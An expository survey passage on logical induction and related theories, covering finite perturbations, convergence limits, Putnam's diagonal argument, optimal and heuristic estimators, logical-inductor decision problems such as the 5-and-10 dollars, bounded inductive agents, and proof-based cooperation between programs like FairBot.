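Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor, a property they call closure under finite perturbations. For example, we could set the price of every sentence to 0 on each of the first million days of a logical inductor and still have a logical inductor.

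To see why, suppose an efficient trader exploits the ruined prices. A second trader can then exploit the original ones. It does nothing for the first million days, then places the same orders as the first trader, using a copy of the ruined prices stored in its program wherever those orders depend on them. From day 1,000,001, both traders pay the same prices, so their worth differs only by the value of the first trader's early trades. Those trades involve finitely many shares, so the difference is limited and the second trader's winnings are unlimited too. But no efficient trader can exploit the original prices, so the first trader cannot exist.

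No finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion. A reasoner whose prices have been excellent for a million days could price every sentence at 0 from then on, and one whose prices have been nonsense could switch tomorrow to those of a logical inductor. An auditor would have to examine the program that produces the prices, as Garrabrant and his co-authors do when they prove that their algorithm meets the criterion.

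### How fast the 2016 algorithm learns

Any guarantee about a particular day must come from a particular algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues defined theirs for clarity rather than speed, and their definitions don't fix its running time, which depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries out prices. For logical inductors in general, Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent calculating each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but they leave its size as an open problem.

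The construction limits how often the algorithm can make certain mistakes. Suppose φ has joined the list of theorems, and trader number 20 buys a share of φ on every later day when φ costs less than 90 cents. TradingFirm contains a copy of this trader with a budget of $1 and its trades scaled by 2⁻²¹. TradingFirm gains less than $1 in total, and its other copies lose at most $2 between them, so this copy can gain at most $3. It gains at least 10 cents times 2⁻²¹ on each day it buys. So once φ is on the list and the trader is active, the price of φ can be below 90 cents on at most 3 × 2²¹/0.1, or about 63 million, days.

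This limit doubles with each further place on the list of traders. If the list goes through programs in order of length, a trader with a 100-bit program comes at roughly place 2¹⁰⁰, so the limit has about 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits. The limit also restricts only how many bad days there are, not when they occur, so the price of φ could stay at 99 cents for a billion days and then fall.

### No computable deadline for learning a pattern

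We have seen that no program can work out, for every sentence, how long to wait before its price must be close to a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. Nor can any program work out, for every pattern, how long to wait before prices must reflect it.

No program can calculate deadlines for provability induction. Such a program would take a margin and an efficient method for writing down sentences, and return a number N. If all the sentences were theorems, the price of the nth sentence on day n would be within the margin of $1 for every n above N. If the method wrote down the same sentence φ every day, N would be a deadline for φ itself. We could therefore calculate a deadline for every sentence, which is impossible.

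The argument applies to every logical inductor over a theory like PA, so neither faster computers nor a better algorithm can get around it. Even extremely late deadlines don't help if a program has to calculate them. But the argument doesn't rule out deadlines that cover only some patterns.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more basic problem about what a computable method can learn. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's programme to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Mercier and colleagues recount that Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine" that extrapolates regularities from data. His diagonal argument shows that every such machine misses some computable regularity.

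1. Take any program that calculates, from the bits observed so far, the probability that the next bit is a 1.
2. As in Dawid's 1985 example, let the next bit be 1 if this probability is below 50%, and 0 otherwise.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, because we can find each bit by running the program.
4. The program never gives the correct next bit a probability above 50%.

Laplace's rule, for example, adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides by the number of observations plus two.

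| Observation | Probability of a 1 under Laplace's rule | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 |

The bits alternate, but Laplace's rule never learns to predict them. We could add a test for alternating bits, but there would still be another sequence that the improved program could not learn.

Putnam's argument applies to a logical inductor's daily prices because a program calculates them. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents, and these sentences form a sequence of the kind he describes. A program can determine whether each one is true, yet the nth sentence's price on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows. This doesn't contradict the theorems about learning patterns, because they cover only patterns that an efficient trader can use, and recalculating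 the inductor's prices takes too long for such a trader.

Putnam's argument shows that no computable set of beliefs can learn to predict every computable sequence of observations. The argument doesn't apply to the limiting beliefs P_∞, because no program can calculate them. They dominate the universal semimeasure, so they learn to predict every such sequence.

### The limitative results of 2026

Mercier and colleagues ask for much less than a universal learning machine. They prove that no coherent probability function for PA is computable.

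1. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to any desired precision.
2. Go through all sentences in order. For each one, accept either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first shows to have a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of them must have.
3. The accepted sentences never contradict PA or one another, since a contradiction has probability 0, and they settle every sentence.
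4. A program could therefore list a completion of PA, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

A program can still approach some coherent functions in the limit, such as the one that results from accepting sentences in turn. That function's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so conditioning on evidence can't change them, but the paper also describes a function that mixes several of this kind and can learn from evidence.

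Mercier and his co-authors don't discuss logical inductors, but P_∞ for PA is coherent, so their theorem implies that P_∞ is not computable. The theorem doesn't apply to the daily prices, which are below a dollar for many theorems. They end by looking for a middle ground between a probability function that assigns probability 1 to every theorem and one that isn't constrained by logic at all. The daily prices of a logical inductor seem to be a good candidate.

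### Are asymptotic guarantees worth having?

Mercier and colleagues nevertheless criticize probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. They argue that, for finite beings, a close estimate is no better than a distant one, because at any finite stage we don't know how close an estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

The critics don't object to long-run guarantees as such. They think Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead dismisses them too quickly, because scientists constantly rely on statistical results about very large samples. But those results come with information about how quickly the error shrinks, and a sensible scientist checks that it shrinks fast enough. The lack of this information is an especially serious problem for logical inductors, because no program can compute, in general, a time by which their error will be small enough.

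Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and is not meant for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable but illustrates an approach now common in statistics and machine learning, that of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. They hope logical induction will provide a similar model for logical uncertainty, in which each trader corrects one kind of inconsistency in a shared set of prices. They also expect designers of AI systems to find it easier to make practical shortcuts reliable if they can relate them to an ideal algorithm known to behave well.

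The defence works best as an answer to doubts about whether a reasoner can have several virtues at once. A single example, however slow, is enough to show that a computable reasoner can have accurate beliefs about her own beliefs and also become coherent in the limit. Such doubts are sometimes correct, as the Sawin-Demski theorem shows. Showing that the mechanism will be useful requires practical methods that use it successfully, and in 2016 "Logical Induction" could offer only a hope of these.

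In the discussion under Yuan's article, Corfield objected that the theory does little to explain what gives mathematicians a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He emphasised analogies, such as Leonhard Euler's hunch that he could factorise (sin x)/x like a polynomial, which led him to the sum of 1/n² over all n. A general theorem by Karl Weierstrass later justified the step. Michael Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies.

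Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied that it could in one sense. Suppose an efficient program writes down two sequences of hard claims from different areas, and the nth claims are usually both true or both false. The prices of the two claims will approach each other, except where the inductor has found a better way to predict them. Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for guessing well, presumably an efficient trader could use it too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

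This reply is reasonable as a claim about the limit, but a program that imitates a mathematician would be very long. It would come so late on TradingFirm's list, with so little weight, that the bound on the algorithm's mistakes would be meaningless in practice. Yuan replied differently, saying that how humans use analogies is probably a question for cognitive science, while the 2016 paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason. Even by that standard, a theory should take into account the resources that thinking uses, as John Baez suggested in the same discussion. Nate Soares, another co-author, hoped that logical induction would lead to such a theory.

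### Optimal estimators for classes of questions

One alternative is to require an efficient algorithm from the start and ask how accurate it can be. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet on whether the number 7614829 on a passing car's licence plate is prime. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime. The number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the probability to 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22%. (It is in fact 271 × 28099.)

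To make such estimates precise, Kosoy considers a class of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over them. An estimator is a program that assigns a probability to the answer "yes" in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if its average squared error exceeds that of any other such program by at most a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.

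For example, suppose someone scrambles a random number by a method that is easy to apply but hard to reverse, then asks whether a particular bit of the original number is 1. If no efficient program can guess that bit better than chance, an estimate of 50% is optimal. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators are calibrated under certain conditions, that their probabilities for incompatible events add up, and that any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

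Optimal estimators exist for every problem if they can use advice, a short string supplied in advance for each k. The advice, which may be impossible to compute, names the best short program for that k. An estimator can do without advice on problems for which a program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. It generates many examples, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

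This approach gives much more direct guarantees about accuracy than logical induction, and its estimators run in polynomial time. But it can't handle a single hard question for each k, such as whether the 10ᵏth digit of π is a 7. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as any efficient program, including one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". One of these two is right at each k, so the estimator's error must be negligible at every k. Without advice, such an estimator therefore exists only if an efficient program can calculate the digits almost perfectly. A logical inductor's prices for these questions tend to 10 cents if the digits look random. Kosoy's definition would give 10% only if we asked about a random position among the first 10ᵏ digits.

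Kosoy also leaves aside claims such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on them. Logical inductors assign probabilities to these claims too. The definition of optimality doesn't avoid the problem of finite time either. An error can be negligible even if it is large for finitely many values of k, so an optimal estimator remains optimal if we ruin its answers for the first million values.

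### Estimates from heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often have an argument for a conjecture that falls short of a proof, and they want to know what to believe based on that argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looks for a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. The estimator would do for these arguments what a proof checker does for proofs.

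The main principle is to treat two claims as independent until someone points out a connection. A random number below a million has about a 1/ln 1,000,000, or 7.2%, chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the probability of both is about 0.52%, which gives roughly 5,200 twin prime pairs below a million. Someone may then point out that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

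The same reasoning gives about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair must be even. Heuristic estimates account for chance but not for connections that nobody has noticed, so they are always open to revision. This is true even when they assign a probability of 1, as this argument does to the twin prime conjecture.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

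- it estimates a constant at its actual value;
- its estimates of sums add up exactly;
- it can take account of proofs;
- irrelevant arguments make no difference;
- repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference;
- it presumes independence when no argument suggests a connection.

They know of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but too hard to calculate. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so they add up to 1. If the only proven bounds on each product are 0 and 1, the midpoint rule estimates each at 1/2, so the estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

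An estimator with these properties would be useful to someone who has to answer one question today. Its estimates would add up exactly for any finite set of arguments, whereas a logical inductor's prices need only add up in the limit. But it would depend on someone else to find the arguments, and a valid new argument could make its estimate worse. Christiano and his co-authors also don't require its estimates to be calibrated. A logical inductor searches for patterns itself, and we know how to build one.

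*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors already have a related property in the limit, where their current prices match their expected later prices.

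## Decisions based on a logical inductor's beliefs

People usually want a probability to help them make a decision, but Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm does not make decisions. An agent whose next move depends on Goldbach's conjecture can't make a logical inductor focus its computation on that sentence, because the criterion covers all sentences at once and doesn't rank them by importance. The 2016 paper leaves open how to direct the computation.

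The agent's own choice causes a deeper difficulty. A program makes that choice, so the inductor is uncertain about it. To compare options, the agent has to ask what would follow from each, but it will take only one, so for the others it is asking what would follow from a falsehood. Conditional prices seem to offer an answer, since they are defined even for claims that later turn out false.

### Choosing between 5 and 10 dollars

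Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 each day. Its utility is the number of dollars divided by 10, so the options are worth 0.5 and 1. The agent uses the day's prices to calculate its expected utility given that it takes the $5 and given that it takes the $10. It takes the $5 if the expected utility given that choice is higher, and otherwise takes the $10.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that with some logical inductors, this agent ends up always taking the $5. In his example, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold the two conditional estimates at the values below.

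| Option | Estimated utility | Actual utility | What happens to bets on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | They pay out, and the estimate is right |
| $10 | About 0 | 1 | They lapse, because the agent takes the $5 |

Conditional bets lapse when their condition is false, so the rich trader loses nothing on its absurd estimate for the $10 and can do the same the next day. Traders with a better estimate are too poor to move the price, and their bets lapse too, so they can't get richer by being right.

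The theorems about patterns don't prevent this. PA proves that taking the $10 gives a utility of 1, so "the agent takes the $10" and "the agent takes the $10 and gets utility 1" must have nearly the same price for large n. But the agent uses the ratio of these prices, which can be anything if both tend to 0. Suppose the first claim costs 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n and the second costs nothing. The conditional price is then 0 instead of a dollar. A trader that sells one share of the first claim and buys one of the second every day gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar in total. It could trade more shares as the gap narrows, but it would then risk ever larger sums while waiting for the deductive process to connect the choice with its payoff.

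Sam Eisenstat pointed out in the discussion of the post that this example has a simple fix. If prices obey truth tables and every sentence already proved is priced at $1, then a proof that the $10 gives utility 1 makes the two prices equal. He added that the example is mainly an illustration, and that the cases of interest are those where the agent can't prove in time what its actions lead to. The agent must then generalise from experience, and it has no experience of an option it never takes.

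### What forced exploration repairs and what it costs

Garrabrant considers an agent that takes any option it thinks it will take with probability below some small threshold, such as 1%. The agent therefore takes the $10 whenever "the agent takes the $10" is priced below one cent. The price settles near one cent, as it does for other self-defeating claims, and the agent takes the $10 on about 1% of days, in a pattern that efficient traders can't predict. Over 10,000 days, about 100 bets on the value of taking the $10 take effect. A trader that values the $10 at nothing loses all of these bets, so the estimate of its value rises and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

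The agent has to actually explore, because the rich trader loses money only when the agent takes the $10. Eisenstat made this point in reply to a reader of the post who asked whether it would be enough to make the market believe that each option had some chance.

Once the agent has learned, exploration costs it $5 on 1% of days, or 5 cents a day on average. Exploration does much more harm if one of the options is disastrous, since an agent that makes thousands of decisions will try that option dozens of times.

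Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an action taken at random may have different effects from the same action taken deliberately. Garrabrant changes the payoffs so that the agent receives one point per dollar, plus 100 points times the probability its own inductor assigns to it taking the $5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down some of the money. With 1% exploration, the scores are as follows:

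| Usual choice | Probability of taking the $5 | Score for the usual choice | Score when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 99% | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| $10 | 1% | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

Whatever the agent usually does, its experiments suggest that taking the $10 earns 5 more points. It therefore learns to take the $10 and scores 11 instead of 104. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction stays the same on exploration days, and the agent never observes that a different habit would have changed the prediction.

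The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to copy its move. If they start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's random defections, so the agent gets a high payoff from them. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

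Garrabrant calls this whole obstacle "untaken actions are not observable".

### When the agent already knows too much

Garrabrant's other obstacle is "no updatelessness for computations". An updateless agent, as in the work on trust in successors, acts on the plan it would have chosen before learning anything. In his example of a problem where this matters, the agent knows the value of a random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor doesn't yet know the bit but can work out what the agent would do for either value. The agent again gets a point per dollar. If the bit is 1, it also gets up to 100 points, according to how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

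| Plan | Score if the bit is 0 | Score if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0, otherwise the $10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that chose a plan before learning the bit would pick the second plan. But Garrabrant's agent already knows the bit when it chooses. If the bit is 0, the agent can't get the bonus, so the $10 is better. If the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, so it still takes the $10. It therefore averages 10 points. Better experiments wouldn't help here, because the predictor is strong enough to foresee exploration.

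Garrabrant thinks the problem is common, though it looks contrived. People who keep secrets often accept a small social disadvantage to behave as they would if they had no secret, and poker players do something similar with good and bad hands. An agent that foresees its mistake would also want to rewrite itself before it learns the bit. A Bayesian can avoid the problem by using her prior to choose a plan, but a logical inductor's early prices can't take the place of a prior.

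### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids conditional estimates. Its agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In each round, the agent picks an option, announces an estimate of that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent didn't pick.

A hypothesis is a rule that does two things in each round: it recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests so far, of the reward received minus the reward promised. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

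- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record in those rounds must tend to minus infinity.

So the agent may keep ignoring a generous promise only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the hypothesis keeps disappointing it.

These conditions are enough to solve the problem of the 5 and 10 dollars. An agent that always took the $5 and estimated 0.5 would reject the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" every day. Coverage would then require the agent to test the hypothesis infinitely often, but every test yields exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some day onwards its estimate must be 1. To avoid overestimating, it must then earn an average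 of 1, which means taking the $10 on all but a vanishing share of days.

The promises are essential because a policy's average reward also depends on which choices it is tested on. Suppose the agent compared two policies only by their average rewards. The first always picks the largest number available. The second picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy on a choice between 0.3 and 0.4, and the second on a choice between 0.6 and 0.9, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. With promises, the first policy can commit to 0.4 on the first choice and 0.9 on the second, and deliver the promised reward both times.

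### An auction instead of a market

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Its total allowance grows without bound, but the average amount handed out per round tends to 0.

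The agent can't overestimate in the long run because its total overestimation is at most the total allowance. A hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate but fails to win must be short of money. Since its allowance is unlimited over time, it must have lost that money in tests.

In the paper's example, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/n to bid with in round n, which adds up to about 14.4 over a million rounds. Suppose it always promises a reward of 1 and delivers 0, and its rivals always bid at least 0.5. Each win then uses up at least 0.5, so it can win at most 28 times in those million rounds, whereas exploring 1% of the time would take 10,000 rounds. But the agent still returns to a bad idea infinitely often, and a theory of average rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't account for the harm a single catastrophe can do.

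The criterion has much the same structure as logical induction.

| | Logical inductor | BRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers | Efficient traders | Efficient hypotheses |
| What they stake money on | The truth of sentences | The reward for following their advice |
| What settles their bets | The list of theorems | The reward the agent receives |
| Sign of failure | A trader has limited losses and unlimited possible winnings | A hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, yet its record doesn't fall without limit |

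In both theories, the reasoner must do more computing than its challengers. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. But a BRIA needs more time than its hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. In exchange, its guarantees are much weaker, since its estimates don't have to respect logical relations between claims. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could add this requirement.

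### What the agent learns to choose

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient rule can always find an option with a guaranteed reward, then in the long run a BRIA's average reward is at least as high as the average guarantee. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent. For example, if a BRIA can either take a known sum or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0 and which it can't predict, it learns to bet on the digit when the sum is below 0.5 and to take the sum when it is above 0.5.

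The theorem about guarantees also covers an offer designed to defeat the agent. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the option it didn't choose, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns that taking the second option always pays nothing, so it settles on the first.

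By the same theorem, a BRIA learns to leave the extra money in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor also foresees its tests. If the predictor doesn't foresee them, as with exploration in Garrabrant's example, leaving the money during a test earns no bonus and the guarantee no longer holds. The theory also doesn't help with the known bit, because the agent sees each problem before choosing and aims only at the reward for that round.

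One could instead combine a logical inductor with random exploration, which Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture could produce a BRIA. They don't want to require randomness, however, partly because of its consequences in the standard theory of learning from expert advice. That theory asks agents to minimise regret, the amount by which the best option would have beaten their choice. Let p be the probability that an agent takes option A, and suppose A pays 0.25 + p/2 and B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes B has no regret but earns 0.25, the lowest possible expected income.

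### Two learning agents in one game

When two BRIAs play each other, each earns in the long run at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. For any outcome that gives each player more than this minimum, Oesterheld and colleagues construct two BRIAs whose play converges as close to that outcome as we like.

Suppose two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.3, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.3. Both agents always estimate their reward at 0.5 and cooperate in 90% of rounds, so each averages at least 0.54. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests every hypothesis that predicts more than 0.5, while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect and expect 1" gets 0.3 in each test, so its record keeps falling and the agent may keep rejecting it.

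Garrabrant's exploring agent learned to defect because its opponent cooperated when it experimented, but in this construction the opponent always defects during experiments. The proof therefore depends on designing the two agents together, and it doesn't show that separately built agents would cooperate. The theorem also allows a pair that earns barely more than 0.3 each. Still, it shows that agents who care only about the current round can cooperate and be rational by this standard, whereas minimising regret leads to defection.

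### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation is easier to establish if the players are programs that can inspect each other. *Math for AI safety* describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle to self-trust, implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on what it can prove about the other's.

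1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If PA proves φ, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and φ is true.
3. PA can verify step 2, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, as long as what PA proves about the programs is true. A practical version has to limit the length of its proofs. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a theorem that two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough, but nobody has established how high that is for a specific proof system. In July 2026, the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

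In *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues put this kind of reasoning into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, including, according to the survey, a version of Critch's theorem. They wrote nine programs and proved what happens in each of the 45 pairings, including each program against itself. An automated system then proved 40 of the 45 results again without human help. When players choose among these programs instead of choosing moves directly, the Prisoner's Dilemma gains many stable cooperative outcomes. The survey also cites a 2025 paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer on programs that run their opponent's code instead of looking for proofs. Such a program occasionally acts without running the other one, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

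None of this work uses logical inductors. The survey introduces them for an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and has no proof of what it will do. The inductor's probability for "the opponent cooperates" would give the agent a degree of confidence, whereas FairBot's search for a proof can only succeed or fail.

The survey doesn't specify how the agent should act on that price, and the choice of rule matters. Suppose two identical agents share a logical inductor, and each cooperates exactly when "the opponent cooperates" is priced above 50 cents. The price then determines whether the claim is true, so the logical induction criterion allows both a price near a dollar, which makes the agents cooperate, and a price near zero, which makes them defect. By contrast, Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate.
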